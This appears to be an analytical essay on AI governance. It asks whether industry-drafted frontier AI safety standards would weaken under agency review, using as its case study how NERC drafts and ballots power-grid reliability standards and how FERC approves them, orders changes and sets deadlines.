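# Can an agency stop industry-drafted frontier AI safety standards from settling on the lowest common denominator?

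## How the power industry drafts grid standards and FERC reviews them

Several US proposals of 2026 would let an industry-funded body write binding safety standards for the most capable AI models while a federal agency reviews them. An industry that writes its own rules has a reason to keep them easy, so much depends on whether the agency can prevent that. The American power industry has worked under this kind of arrangement for two decades. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-based nonprofit, drafts the grid's reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a federal agency, decides whether they take effect.

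In AI, a frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose models. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a document a developer publishes on how it tests for and limits severe risks. An evaluation requirement is a rule on which dangerous abilities a developer must test a model for, how it must test for them, and what result triggers action. It might require a developer to measure, before release, how much a model helps untrained people plan how to make a pathogen, and to act if the help exceeds a stated amount. A mitigation requirement is a rule on the safeguards a developer must have in place once a model reaches a stated level of danger. It might require the developer to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, well enough that a criminal group could not steal them.

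### Voluntary rules, a blackout and a law

The bulk power system is the part of the grid that carries large amounts of electricity between regions. The U.S. Code's *Electric reliability* section defines it as the facilities and control systems needed to run the connected transmission network, plus the energy from power plants needed to keep that network stable. The definition excludes the local lines that run to homes and shops. Because transmission lines connect utilities to each other, a failure at one can spread to its neighbors within minutes.

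*Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, by two FERC lawyers, First and Faugust (2025), traces the industry's self-regulation back to 1962, when utilities set up an informal committee to write voluntary "operating guides". After the Great Northeast Blackout of 1965, the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, recommended something firmer, and in 1968 the utilities formed the council that later became NERC. Its criteria were also voluntary. Compliance rested on peer pressure and self-interest, since every owner of part of a shared network has reason to want the other owners to look after their parts.

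Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024), in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, think self-regulation was enough when regulated monopolies ran nearly all of the power industry, but doubt that it is enough now. Competition in the 1990s weakened the incentive to be cautious, because companies with rivals could not expect to pass the cost on to customers as monopolies had. By 1998 a NERC panel and a Department of Energy task force had both concluded that reliability rules had to be mandatory. They took as their model the securities industry, where bodies such as the National Association of Securities Dealers made and enforced rules for brokers, overseen by a federal commission.

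NERC then led the drafting of a law to give itself that role. It worked out the text with its stakeholders and the Department of Energy, and its board approved it in February 1999. Supporters ranged from the association of publicly owned utilities to Enron. Over the next few years, members of Congress put the language into several bills, but none passed.

On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight US states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies had violated NERC's standards and that the violations had contributed directly to the outage. Trees had touched power lines, operators had lacked working alarms and other tools to see what was happening, and their training had not prepared them to react.

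Congress responded in August 2005 by adding Section 215 to the Federal Power Act, using NERC's language "almost verbatim", according to First and Faugust. The blackout was strong evidence for enforcement, because companies had broken good rules, but much weaker evidence about who should write the rules. Congress accepted the industry's answer to that question too. FERC certified NERC under the new law in 2006, and the first mandatory standards followed in 2007.

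### From a request to a filing

NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a white paper from a task force that its board created to speed up standards development, describes the ordinary process. Anyone may request a new or changed standard. The request goes to the Standards Committee, whose members are elected by segments of the industry. The committee can accept the request, send it back for more work, reject it or delay a decision. If it accepts, it invites comments for 30 days and appoints a drafting team, mostly industry volunteers supported by NERC staff. The volunteers are engineers and compliance specialists with other jobs, and NERC has had trouble finding enough of them.

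The team writes a draft, and NERC posts it for at least 45 days of public comment. During the first 30 days, members of the ballot body (registered companies and other voters, in ten segments) may join the pool that will vote on that standard. The pool votes in the last ten days, and a draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. If it fails, the team normally answers the comments, revises the draft and tries again. The task force complained that the cycle had taken on a "Lather, Rinse, Repeat" nature. It also reported that commenters often read a draft "through a compliance lens", considering how an auditor might later use the wording against them, and that drafts had repeatedly failed as a result. These criticisms are somewhat more credible because most of the task force's members came from power companies.

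One recent standard shows how long this can take. It requires the owners of transmission lines to identify which of their substations could cause a widespread grid collapse if an attacker disabled them. In December 2022, as reports of attacks on substations were rising, FERC told NERC to examine whether the existing rule was adequate. NERC's staff found that owners were carrying out the required risk assessments inconsistently, and a team began revising the standard. According to the papers for NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), the successive drafts fared as follows.

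| End of ballot | Approval |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | 11.67% |
| November 2024 | 47.37% |
| July 2025 | 57.27% |
| May 2026 | 79.21% |

Nearly three and a half years passed between FERC's order and a draft that the industry would accept. The percentages alone don't show why support grew, since a team can win votes by explaining a draft, fixing it or loosening it. Some owners wanted to repeat the assessment only every 60 months if they had found no critical substations, but the team kept the interval at 36 months. It did let each owner justify which type of short circuit to simulate at a substation, instead of requiring the three-phase fault, which is generally the most severe. The team reasoned that another type could do more damage in some places. The engineering argument is reasonable, but this approach leaves more to the judgment of the companies whose inconsistent assessments had prompted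 the revision.

A draft that passes goes to NERC's board of trustees. Section 215 requires NERC to have rules that keep it independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid, while giving them fair representation. The board adopts the standard, and NERC files it with FERC and the Canadian authorities. Under a special rule, Section 321, the board can also finish a regulator-ordered standard that the ballot body will not pass.

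NERC is now rebuilding much of this process. In February 2026 its board accepted the task force's recommendations. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) summarizes them as twice-yearly priority-setting, wider pools of experts, simpler ballots and a faster track for urgent projects. NERC's staff also want to retire the Standards Committee and are exploring whether AI could produce a "version zero" of each standard. They plan to bring the new rules to the board in spring 2027. The industry keeps a say in these reforms because changes to the manual that governs drafting and voting need a two-thirds vote of the ballot body.

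### FERC's decision

Once a standard reaches FERC, the public may comment, and the commissioners then apply a short legal test. Under Section 215(d) (U.S. Code, 2014), FERC may approve a standard that it finds to be "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest." Congress assembled that phrase from older parts of the Federal Power Act that dealt with matters such as electricity rates and mergers, not reliability. The test therefore doesn't specify how strict a standard must be. Another part of Section 215 calls for "an adequate level of reliability", which also leaves the required strictness open.

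The statute requires FERC to "give due weight to the technical expertise" of NERC on the content of a standard, although FERC owes NERC no deference on how a standard affects competition. FERC has read this duty narrowly. In its 2006 rules, it said that due weight does not amount to a presumption in NERC's favor and that NERC must justify each proposal. It added in 2010 that if NERC fails to explain the technical case for a standard, FERC has nothing in the record to give weight to. On this reading, an agency with competent engineers can disagree with the drafting body but has to address its reasons.

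FERC has four main powers over standards, and one conspicuous gap, which First and Faugust describe from the statute and FERC's own orders.

| Power | What FERC may do | Where the power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Make a standard binding in the continental United States | NERC must first have proposed it |
| Remand | Refuse a standard and send it back to NERC | FERC may not correct the text |
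| Direct | Order NERC to submit a new or changed standard on a specific matter, and set a deadline | NERC chooses the wording and may offer an equally effective alternative |
| Penalize | Investigate and fine violators, and hear appeals against penalties that NERC or a regional body imposes | Only for breaches of approved standards, up to a legal maximum |
| Write the text | None | NERC drafts every standard, including those that FERC orders |

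The power to direct NERC matters most to this design, because without it FERC could only wait for NERC's proposals and approve or reject them. Because FERC treats approval and direction as separate acts, it can put an imperfect standard into force and, in the same order, tell NERC to improve it, so the public has some protection while the drafting team works. The statute does not mention deadlines for NERC's response, but FERC wrote regulations that let it set them, as long as they leave time for an open drafting process.

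FERC has more control over NERC's procedures than over its standards. It approves NERC's budget and bylaws, and it may propose a change to NERC's rules and put it into effect after public comment. An agency that cannot write standards can therefore still change how they are written. Section 215 does not allow any reliability standard to require a company to build new power plants or transmission lines.

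A 2026 case involving the data centers that run AI shows how a FERC directive works. Since 2022 NERC had studied incidents in which large computing sites suddenly disconnected from the grid, which planners' models had not predicted. It opened a standards project in March 2026, and in July FERC ordered it to file mandatory standards for such sites (Patel 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The proposed standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

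Eight months from project to filing is very fast for NERC. The directive doesn't fully explain the speed, since NERC had already planned in March to file by the end of the year. The speed also doesn't show how strict the standards are. In April NERC had proposed to register computing sites that draw 20 megawatts or more and connect at 60 kilovolts or above, but the standards in October's ballot applied only from 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. There may be sound reasons for the higher thresholds, but they exempt more sites. NERC also planned in June to begin with "foundational" duties, such as sharing data and studying new connections. It put off to a later phase any requirement that a site stay connected through a voltage disturbance, although sudden disconnections had prompted the project.

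### Enforcement

Once FERC approves a standard, six regional bodies do most of the monitoring and enforcement under agreements with NERC. They audit companies, make spot checks and collect companies' reports of their own violations. NERC's register has usually listed between 1,200 and 1,400 companies, but it grew to more than 1,800 after FERC pressed NERC to add more owners and operators of wind, solar and similar plants. In 2025, FERC could impose penalties of up to $1,584,648 per violation per day.

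Outages caused by trees give some idea of what mandatory rules achieved. A standard now requires transmission owners to manage the vegetation under and beside their lines. Trees have still caused outages over the past twenty years, but none has cascaded across the grid as in 2003. The worst cut power to about 40,000 customers in 2007. First and Faugust, who work for the agency that approved the standard, say the absence of another cascade may be due to the rule or to "sheer luck".

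## What "lowest common denominator" means in a standard

Section 215 doesn't specify how strict a reliability standard must be, so FERC wrote a rough test in February 2006, before it certified NERC. The test is in paragraphs 328 to 330 of *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization*, usually known as Order No. 672.

FERC said a standard must not "simply reflect a compromise" based on the least effective practice in North America if that practice fails to protect the grid adequately. It called such a standard the "lowest common denominator" and warned that it would not hesitate to send back an inadequate one. A standard need not follow the "best practice" regardless of cost or of how a region has built its grid, as long as it achieves its goal "effectively and efficiently". The drafting body may consider compliance costs and company size, but it may not settle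 for "less than excellence" solely to spare companies reasonable expenses, and small owners must pay for their own compliance.

In an invented example, some utilities check their lines for encroaching trees every year, others every two years and the laxest every five. A five-year rule would copy the least effective practice, but it would be a lowest common denominator in FERC's sense only if trees could grow into the lines within five years. A three-year rule would be stricter than the worst practice but might still be too weak, and if it were, FERC could remand it too. The test therefore depends mostly on the word "adequately", which FERC gave no way to measure. FERC also used "excellence" in the next paragraph without explaining how it relates to adequacy, so later commissioners can apply the test strictly or leniently.

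FERC refused to presume in NERC's favor even when a standard came from an accredited industry process. It said such a process cannot rule out discrimination or harm to competition, which is a narrower concern than whether the standard is too weak. Still, NERC could not defend a standard just by pointing to the industry's vote.

### Minimums, compromises and capture

Every binding standard sets a minimum that companies may exceed but may not fall below. A minimum can be demanding, so a standard is not flawed merely because some companies already do more than it requires.

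A compromise can also be honest, because engineers disagree about what the evidence supports and equipment takes time to build and install. Under Order No. 672, FERC weighs the urgency of a requirement against the time companies need to prepare their procedures, software and staff. A drafting team might allow an extra year because suppliers cannot deliver sooner, in which case the public loses little, or because the draft was a few percentage points short of passing. The text may be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires reading the earlier drafts, the comments and the team's replies.

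Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, concerns who controls a decision rather than what a standard requires, so it can occur without a lowest-common-denominator standard, and vice versa. A captured agency might approve a strict and costly standard that keeps small rivals out of the market. An independent agency might approve a weak one because its engineers overlooked the flaw.

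### Five signs of a weak text

Five features of a standard suggest that its requirements are too low. Each can have a good engineering reason, so each justifies a closer look but isn't proof on its own.

*A low threshold* is a number that demands little. After several incidents in which large amounts of solar power dropped off the grid, NERC's specialists found that companies did not have to report such events. The reporting rule covered only losses above a size that suited conventional power plants. NERC had to rely on voluntary reports, which took much longer to arrive. (The number itself was high, but the demand on companies was low.)

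*Vague wording* lets two companies do very different work and both comply. The revised substation standard lets owners choose and justify the short circuit they simulate. It describes that short circuit only as a "Fault", and commenters asked whether that was clear enough. Order No. 672 calls for requirements that are "clear and unambiguous" and for an objective measure of compliance. An auditor can examine an owner's written justification, but it is a much less objective measure than a specified fault.

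*An open exemption* leaves out equipment or companies that matter. In June 2025, FERC approved a standard for detecting intruders inside the computer networks that run the grid. It covered the protected core of those networks but omitted systems outside the core that control electronic and physical access. An attacker who took over one of those systems could use it to reach the core, so FERC ordered NERC to submit an extension covering them by September 2026. Other standards let a company excuse itself under certain conditions, as the cold-weather rules for power plants do.

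*A distant or missing deadline* can make a strict requirement ineffective. The substation standard that the 2026 revision would replace lets an owner that has found no critical substation wait 60 months before checking again, although the grid around it may change considerably in that time. The revision's 36-month interval is clearly stricter for these owners but slightly looser for owners of critical substations, who had to repeat the assessment every 30 months.

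The lowest possible floor is *no standard at all*, which is easy to overlook because there is no text to criticize. Data centers had no standard when NERC issued an alert about their sudden disconnections in spring 2026. NERC addressed the alert, which listed "essential actions", to transmission companies and grid operators, not to the data centers. On July 16, FERC ordered NERC to file standards by December 31 (Meier, *NERC Computational Load Update*, 2026). FERC considered it "imperative" that NERC act, given the growth in demand from data centers (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks*, 2026). Six days after the order, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia led many data centers to switch to backup power. The grid lost about 3,000 megawatts of demand, and its frequency spiked across the eastern grid. Control systems restored the frequency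 more slowly than usual, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* (2026).

### How NERC counts the vote

The industry's ballot rules help explain why drafts might end up with such weaknesses. They come from NERC's Standard Processes Manual, and NERC reproduced them in its 2025 white paper.

At least 75% of the ballot pool must respond. Within each segment, NERC divides the yes votes by the total of yes votes and those no votes that come with comments. Call this share *f*. Abstentions and no votes without comments count toward the 75% but don't affect *f*. A segment with ten or more voters has a weight, *w*, of 1. A smaller segment has a weight of 0.1 for each voter. Then:

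Approval = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₀f₁₀) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀)

A draft passes if the result is at least two-thirds. The calculation excludes segments in which nobody votes yes or no, as NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) shows. A voting report by NERC (2008) gives the same quorum and two-thirds majority.

The following numbers are invented. A drafting team proposes that power plants test certain protective equipment every year, and five segments vote.

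| Segment (invented votes) | Yes | No, with comments | Weight | Weight × share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 60 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.750 |
| Utilities that serve customers | 48 | 12 | 1.0 | 0.800 |
| Utilities that depend on others' lines | 30 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.500 |
| Generators | 9 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.450 |
| Small customers | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.400 |
| Total | 151 | 73 | 4.4 | 2.900 |

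In a simple count, 67.4% of voters favor the draft, which would be enough to pass it. The weighted figure is 2.9 ÷ 4.4, or 65.9%, so the draft fails with 34.1% of the weighted vote against it.

The team needs only a little more support, which it can get most easily from the generators because each casts a twentieth of its segment's vote, while each transmission owner casts an eightieth. If the team lengthens the testing interval from one year to three and one generator changes sides, approval rises to 67.0% and the draft passes. The four small customers may dislike the change, and they could defeat the draft by voting no. But if there is no testing rule yet, a three-year interval is better for them than nothing, so they have reason to keep voting yes.

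A real team faces similar pressure because NERC normally closes the ballot pool after the first ballot, so the extra votes have to come from the same people. Support for a transmission operations standard rose from 60.21% (NERC, *Project 2014-03 TOP-001-3 Ballot Results*, 2014) to 72.43% two months later (NERC, *Project 2014-03 TOP-001-3 Ballot Results*, 2015). The pool had 379 members both times.

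The history of the solar reporting rule is more informative than such figures. Its first draft received 32.34% approval in September 2023, and its second received 91.37% in January 2026. NERC told its board that the industry recognized the final thresholds and that they would "minimize concerns" about making reports mandatory. The team also aimed not to miss any event worth reporting, and the new rule is stricter than the old one, which missed these events. So the team seems to have strengthened the standard while accommodating the voters, though the improvement may be smaller than it could have been.

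### Who votes

NERC's *CIP-014-3 Ballot Result Summary* gives the full count for a failed ballot on an earlier version of the substation standard.

| Segment | Yes | No, with comments | Weight | Weight × share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 43 | 31 | 1.0 | 0.581 |
| Regional grid operators | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.500 |
| Load-serving entities | 36 | 23 | 1.0 | 0.610 |
| Transmission-dependent utilities | 6 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.545 |
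| Generators | 29 | 26 | 1.0 | 0.527 |
| Brokers and marketers | 22 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.524 |
| Large customers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small customers | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Regulators and other government bodies | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Regional reliability bodies | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.400 |
| Total | 147 | 108 | 6.4 | 3.888 |

Approval was 60.75% (3.888 of 6.4 points). Eleven transmission-dependent utilities had as much weight as 74 transmission owners, so each utility's vote counted almost seven times as much as an owner's. Customers and government bodies together held 0.2 of the 6.4 points.

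That absence can decide a ballot. If ten voters had turned out in each of the two customer segments and the government segment, and all had voted yes, approval would have been 6.688 ÷ 9.2, or 72.7%, with every other vote unchanged, and the draft would have passed. Real customers would not always take the stricter side, since they pay for reliability through their bills. But they also suffer the blackouts, and the ballot result hardly reflects how they would weigh higher bills against fewer blackouts.

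Low turnout from outside the industry is a lasting problem. NERC's staff found that membership of the ballot body fell 15% from 2017 to 2024. Four of the ten segments have never reached full weight, and the two customer segments are chronically short of members. Many companies that must obey the standards don't take part either. A company that owns lines, runs power plants and trades electricity may vote once in each segment it qualifies for. Some respondents to a survey by NERC's task force complained that large integrated utilities can dominate the process this way.

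### From the voting rule to a weak text

The case that the ballot weakens standards rests on five premises.

1. A draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote.
2. Companies that would have to comply hold most of the weight.
3. Each company pays for its own compliance, while much of the harm from a blackout falls on others, so many companies want a weaker rule than the public would.
4. Voters who want a strict rule prefer a weak one to none, so a team loses few of their votes by weakening a draft.
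5. The team wants its draft to pass, and weakening it is often the easiest way to win votes.

If all of these hold, the team will weaken the text until it satisfies the voter whose support brings the total to two-thirds.

The first two are true of NERC's ordinary process. In the ballot above, utilities, generators and traders held five of the 6.4 points. The third is true of many companies but not all, because a blackout can damage a company's own equipment and a regulated monopoly can often recover the cost of compliance from its customers.

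The fourth depends on what happens if a draft fails. If no standard exists yet, those who want a strict one have little to bargain with, because a failed draft leaves the industry with no rule at all. If a strict standard is already in force, it stays in force, and companies that want to loosen it need a two-thirds vote. The pressure toward weak rules should therefore be strongest for new dangers. But if FERC orders a standard, NERC must produce one whether or not the industry votes for it, and FERC and NERC fought over that conflict in 2010.

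The fifth premise is the least secure, since a draft can win votes without being weakened. Extending network monitoring to access systems added duties, yet the proposal won 84.33% on its first ballot and 87.33% on its last. This shows that companies sometimes accept more work with little resistance, though it probably helped that FERC had ordered the extension. A revised standard on keeping solar, wind and battery plants connected through disturbances also passed its industry ballot with 88.12%, according to NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026), but that percentage doesn't show how strict the revised text is.

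Even if every premise holds, the standard would end up above the lowest practice in the industry. If the voters are lined up from most to least demanding, the team has to satisfy the voter two-thirds of the way along and can ignore everyone beyond. The least effective companies get their way only if they hold more than a third of the voting weight. A unanimity rule would give each of them a veto, so "lowest common denominator" describes its likely result better than that of NERC's rule. The more realistic danger on the grid is a standard that a large, moderately reluctant part of the industry finds comfortable.

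### The case for broad consent

Many people in the power industry consider the two-thirds threshold a strength. In the task force's survey, supporters thought it helped keep poorly supported standards from passing, and many thought drafts needed repeated rounds of comments and ballots to refine them. The engineers who run substations know which requirements would fail in practice. Companies may also carry out a rule more willingly if they have agreed to it, and a moderate rule that operators follow can protect the grid better than a severe one that they misunderstand or cannot meet.

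The point about practical knowledge is right, as the choice of fault in the substation standard shows. But a drafting team can learn such things from comments without giving the commenters a veto. NERC counts a no vote only if it comes with comments, which provides some of this benefit because opponents have to write something the team can answer. But the task force also found that some people vote no because they have not read the draft, and that a company's vote may differ from its management's position, so the benefit is smaller than it looks.

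NERC's *White Paper One-page Summary* lists several options for reform, including a notice-and-comment process, a standing ballot body, and smaller adjustments to the present one. Under notice and comment, NERC would publish a draft and consider the responses. NERC's board has since opted for a simpler ballot instead. The drawback of a process without a vote is that the drafting team would have less reason to take objections seriously.

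The claim about better compliance is harder to judge. Nearly every NERC standard has passed the same kind of ballot, so few standards written without the industry's consent are available for comparison.

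## Directives that order a stronger standard without writing it

If the industry's vote leaves a standard too weak, FERC's main remedy is to order NERC to strengthen it. Section 215(d)(5), in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, lets FERC do this on its own initiative or after a complaint, if it considers the new or changed standard appropriate for carrying out the law. FERC doesn't have to wait for a blackout or show that NERC has done anything wrong. If NERC disobeys, another paragraph lets FERC take any "necessary or appropriate" action against it.

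Congress considered giving FERC more authority over reliability standards, according to *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC?* (Moot, 2010). Senator Daschle proposed that FERC have broad authority to set the standards, much as it has over the rules of electricity markets. Senator Thomas, who offered a rival proposal, objected that the work was very technical and would take large resources, and that a US agency would be setting standards for a grid that extends into Canada and Mexico. Congress chose Thomas's model, so FERC can choose the subject of a standard but cannot write it.

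### Approving a weak standard and ordering a better one

In 2006 NERC asked FERC to make 107 of its standards mandatory. Companies already followed most of them voluntarily, but NERC acknowledged that they needed "significant improvements". FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), usually known as Order No. 693, approved 83 standards, put off a decision on the other 24 until NERC supplied more information, and remanded none. The order also told NERC to improve 56 of the 83 standards it approved.

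Xcel, a utility, questioned whether FERC could legally approve a standard conditionally. FERC replied that it had attached no conditions, because it approves standards under one paragraph of Section 215 and orders changes under another. Companies therefore had to obey each approved standard until FERC approved a replacement. FERC reasoned that remanding the standards would have left nothing binding in the meantime.

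In Order No. 791, FERC approved a new generation of cybersecurity standards and also told NERC to deal with the phrase "identify, assess, and correct" in the compliance language. Two utility associations asked what companies should do in the meantime. FERC expected companies to go ahead with the technical controls, according to The National Law Review's *Electric Reliability Actions at FERC (Federal Energy Regulatory Commission) Open Meeting*, so the dispute over wording didn't delay the protections.

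FERC has also approved standards and asked for evidence instead of a change. When it approved a revised tree-clearance standard in 2013, it told NERC to run tests, or hire someone to run them, and report the results. FERC can then use the data to decide whether the standard needs to be stricter.

The ballot remains a problem after a weak standard is approved. Companies content with that standard lose nothing by voting down a stronger draft, because the weak one stays in force. The pressure to improve it has to come from the directive and from FERC's willingness to insist on an answer.

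### Where guidance becomes dictation

A sufficiently detailed directive would amount to writing the standard. In its comments on the draft of Order No. 693, NERC argued that FERC should state an objective or a deficiency and should not prescribe "a particular requirement, metric, or specific language". FERC agreed that a directive should leave room for viable alternatives, but said that without some detail NERC might not know how to respond. FERC therefore decided that it may suggest a specific fix, but that NERC may offer a different one if it demonstrates that the alternative will meet FERC's concern as efficiently and effectively.

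Suppose companies must inspect a certain device every three years, and FERC orders NERC to make sure they find faults sooner, suggesting yearly inspections. NERC could instead propose sensors that check the device continuously, if it showed that they would catch faults at least as early, but it could not propose inspections every two years merely because more companies would vote for them. FERC's suggestion sets a minimum level of strictness even though NERC doesn't have to adopt it. The rule works only if FERC has engineers who can tell whether an alternative is equivalent.

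In 2010 NERC and several trade associations complained that FERC was starting to dictate the content of standards. FERC denied this and rejected the argument that NERC only had to consider a directive. It said NERC had to respond but could choose how. First and Faugust explain that anyone who disagrees with a directive can ask FERC to reconsider and then go to court, but NERC must comply once the directive is final.

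Moot, a former general counsel of FERC who later represented utilities, thought the number of directives mattered more than the legal line. He argued that if FERC kept ordering changes to most standards, its promise not to prescribe their content would be an "empty gesture". He wanted FERC to concentrate on broad objectives, such as filling a gap where no standard existed or fixing a major flaw in an existing one, and to leave the details to the industry. He also described growing friction over Order No. 693. FERC's staff thought drafting teams often misread the directives, while the teams often found the staff heavy-handed.

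The friction was real, but Moot's proposal doesn't resolve a drawback of broad objectives. The broader the objective, the more easily a weak standard can satisfy it. An order to "reduce the risk of attacks on substations" would allow a standard in which each company assesses itself and nobody checks the result, unless the order also called for an outside reviewer. Detailed orders take more time and use up goodwill, but they make it harder for a drafting team to bargain away the most important requirements.

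FERC has sometimes backed down before issuing a directive. In 2006 its staff considered NERC's original tree-clearance standard too lax and suggested a stricter one. NERC described the technical work behind its version and called the staff's alternative "an extreme measure", and FERC sided with NERC.

### Hundreds of orders and slow answers

Order No. 693 contained more than 330 directives. In Order No. 706, issued in 2008, FERC approved the first mandatory cybersecurity standards and ordered 106 changes to them. These two orders account for roughly half of the directives FERC issued in the first nine years.

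| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Directives from January 2007 to March 2016 | 819, in 76 orders |
| Directives that NERC reported having addressed by March 2016 | 773 |
| Directives still outstanding then | 46 |
| Share of Order No. 693 directives answered after three years | About 15% |
| Time NERC expected in 2007 for most standards | 12 months |
| Time NERC expected in 2007 for complicated standards | 15 months |
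| Average time by 2010 | 21.7 months |

NERC eventually addressed 94% of FERC's directives, but the public had to rely for years on standards that FERC considered deficient. After three years, NERC had answered only about 50 of the 330 or more directives in Order No. 693.

The 15% figure may make NERC's progress look slower than it was. NERC had grouped its work into 31 projects, one of which covered 19 standards, so it could work on many directives for a long time before answering any of them. FERC also added to the delay by ordering so much at once. The American Public Power Association warned in 2007 that the industry had limited capacity to reevaluate all the standards, prepare for enforcement and run the grid at the same time.

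Weak deadlines were another problem. NERC asked FERC not to set delivery dates because it could not guarantee when the industry would reach consensus on complex matters. FERC insisted on a schedule but let NERC miss a date if it explained why and said when it would finish. In March 2010, FERC set firm deadlines for two delayed standards and ordered NERC to change its rules so that the industry's vote could not block a directive. After that, FERC issued fewer directives, and NERC cleared most of the backlog. Having fewer new directives and facing more pressure from FERC probably both helped NERC, but the totals don't show which mattered more.

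NERC responded much faster to the June 2025 order to extend network monitoring to access systems. Its Standards Committee accepted the project in July, and the extension passed its final ballot the following March, well ahead of FERC's deadline. According to NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), NERC asked FERC whether companies would have to monitor all communications on the parts of the network involved, and FERC answered in August 2025 that it meant only the communication paths between the protected devices. That answer may have made the extension easier to accept, and it shows that FERC and NERC can still settle how demanding a directive is after FERC has issued it.

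### From gunfire to a security standard

In April 2013, gunfire knocked out a PG&E substation in San Jose, California. Energy Policy Update (2014) says the resulting attention led FERC to act. At the time, no reliability standard specifically required companies to protect the grid against physical attack. On March 7, 2014, FERC ordered NERC to file one within 90 days.

Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Develop Reliability Standards to Address Physical Security* (2014) notes that FERC accepted there was no "one size fits all" way to protect critical sites. FERC therefore prescribed steps for companies to follow, but no particular fences, cameras or guards. NERC's Standards Committee shortened the usual comment and ballot periods, and NERC filed its proposal on May 23, only 77 days after FERC's directive. FERC approved it that November in Order No. 802, *Physical Security Reliability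 Standard* (2014), which lets readers compare what FERC requested with what it received.

| What FERC asked for in March 2014 | What NERC's standard required |
|---|---|
| Owners or operators identify facilities whose loss could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures | Transmission owners identify such substations and their control centers, but only "widespread" instability counts |
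| Someone other than the owner verifies the list | An unaffiliated third party verifies it, but the owner may reject a recommendation if it documents a technical reason |
| The verifier and FERC have a procedure for adding or removing facilities | The verifier may recommend changes, but FERC has no such procedure |
| Owners or operators evaluate threats to their critical facilities | They must do so |
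| Owners or operators prepare and carry out a security plan | They must do so, and they choose the measures |
| Someone with suitable expertise reviews the evaluation and the plan | An unaffiliated third party reviews both, but the company may reject its advice if it documents its reasons |

NERC's standard included most of what FERC wanted and gave companies duties that no earlier standard had imposed. But two of the differences between the standard and what FERC wanted could shorten the list of protected sites.

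One was the word "widespread", which NERC had not defined. FERC pointed out that, depending on its meaning, companies might identify fewer critical facilities than FERC had intended, and the standard might be unenforceable. NERC said it had used the word to keep the focus on failures that spread beyond a local area. It did not oppose a change but wanted to be free to propose other wording. Some power companies supported removing the word, including Pepco, which worried that auditors would second-guess its reading. Removing it would therefore serve both Pepco's wish for a clear rule and FERC's aim of a stronger one. FERC gave NERC six months from the order's effective date to remove the word or fix the problem another way. The version of the test in NERC's 2026 board papers no longer contains the word.

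The other difference was that FERC had no procedure for changing an owner's list. In July 2014, FERC proposed ordering NERC to let government authorities add or remove facilities. It dropped the proposal in November, saying it could deal with the problem through enforcement, particularly targeted audits. An audit can reveal a poor risk assessment, but it is a less direct remedy than adding a substation to the list. FERC still concluded that NERC had satisfied the March order, although FERC had given up some of what it had asked for.

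The standard's first requirement, the risk assessment, later proved weak because owners carried it out inconsistently. In a December 2022 order, FERC asked whether the standard covered the right facilities, whether its risk assessment was adequate, and whether all transmission substations and primary control centers should have a minimum level of protection. The resulting revision, CIP-014-4, reached NERC's board in June 2026.

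The revision is stricter in several ways. Each owner must have a written method with criteria for judging the results, and must run dynamic studies, which simulate how the grid behaves from moment to moment after a disturbance. Owners must also identify and account for nearby substations, and companies that share a substation must document who does what. But these changes mostly address FERC's second question. NERC's summary for its board lists no minimum protection for every substation.

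The first version took 77 days, whereas the revision took almost three and a half years to win the industry's approval. FERC's 2014 directive set a deadline. In 2022 FERC ordered only an evaluation, and NERC's board papers list no pertinent FERC directives for the revision. The difference suggests that a binding order with a deadline speeds up drafting considerably, but the tasks also differed. The first version could pass quickly partly because it let each owner decide how to assess its own substations. The revision had to settle those methods, which was harder to agree on.

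### Other cases in which FERC acted first

Physical security is one of a handful of subjects on which FERC ordered a new standard without waiting for NERC to propose one. According to First and Faugust, in all these cases the danger to the grid was significant and FERC doubted that NERC would deal with it soon enough on its own.

In 2013, FERC ordered standards for geomagnetic storms, which occur when solar activity disturbs the earth's magnetic field and can drive harmful currents through power lines. In 2014 it approved the first standard, on how to operate the grid during a storm. In 2016 it ordered a standard for supply chains, through which compromised equipment or software can reach a power company.

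Order No. 901, from 2023, was much larger. It concerned solar plants, wind farms and batteries that connect to the grid through inverters, which convert their output into the form of current the grid uses. NERC had already reported at least a dozen events in which many such plants reacted badly to an ordinary grid fault. NERC was working on the problem, but too slowly for FERC, which identified four areas that needed new rules: data sharing, checks on computer models, planning and operating studies, and the plants' performance during disturbances. First and Faugust counted more than 60 directives in these areas.

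FERC also divided the work into three groups, with deadlines in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and said it expected all the standards to be enforceable well before 2030. This avoided one weakness of Order No. 693, which had let NERC propose most of its own timetable. NERC met the first deadline in November 2024, although its standard on how plants ride through disturbances had failed several ballots. Moot had recommended that FERC give up detailed guidance, but FERC kept it, again allowing equally effective alternatives, and added firmer deadlines.

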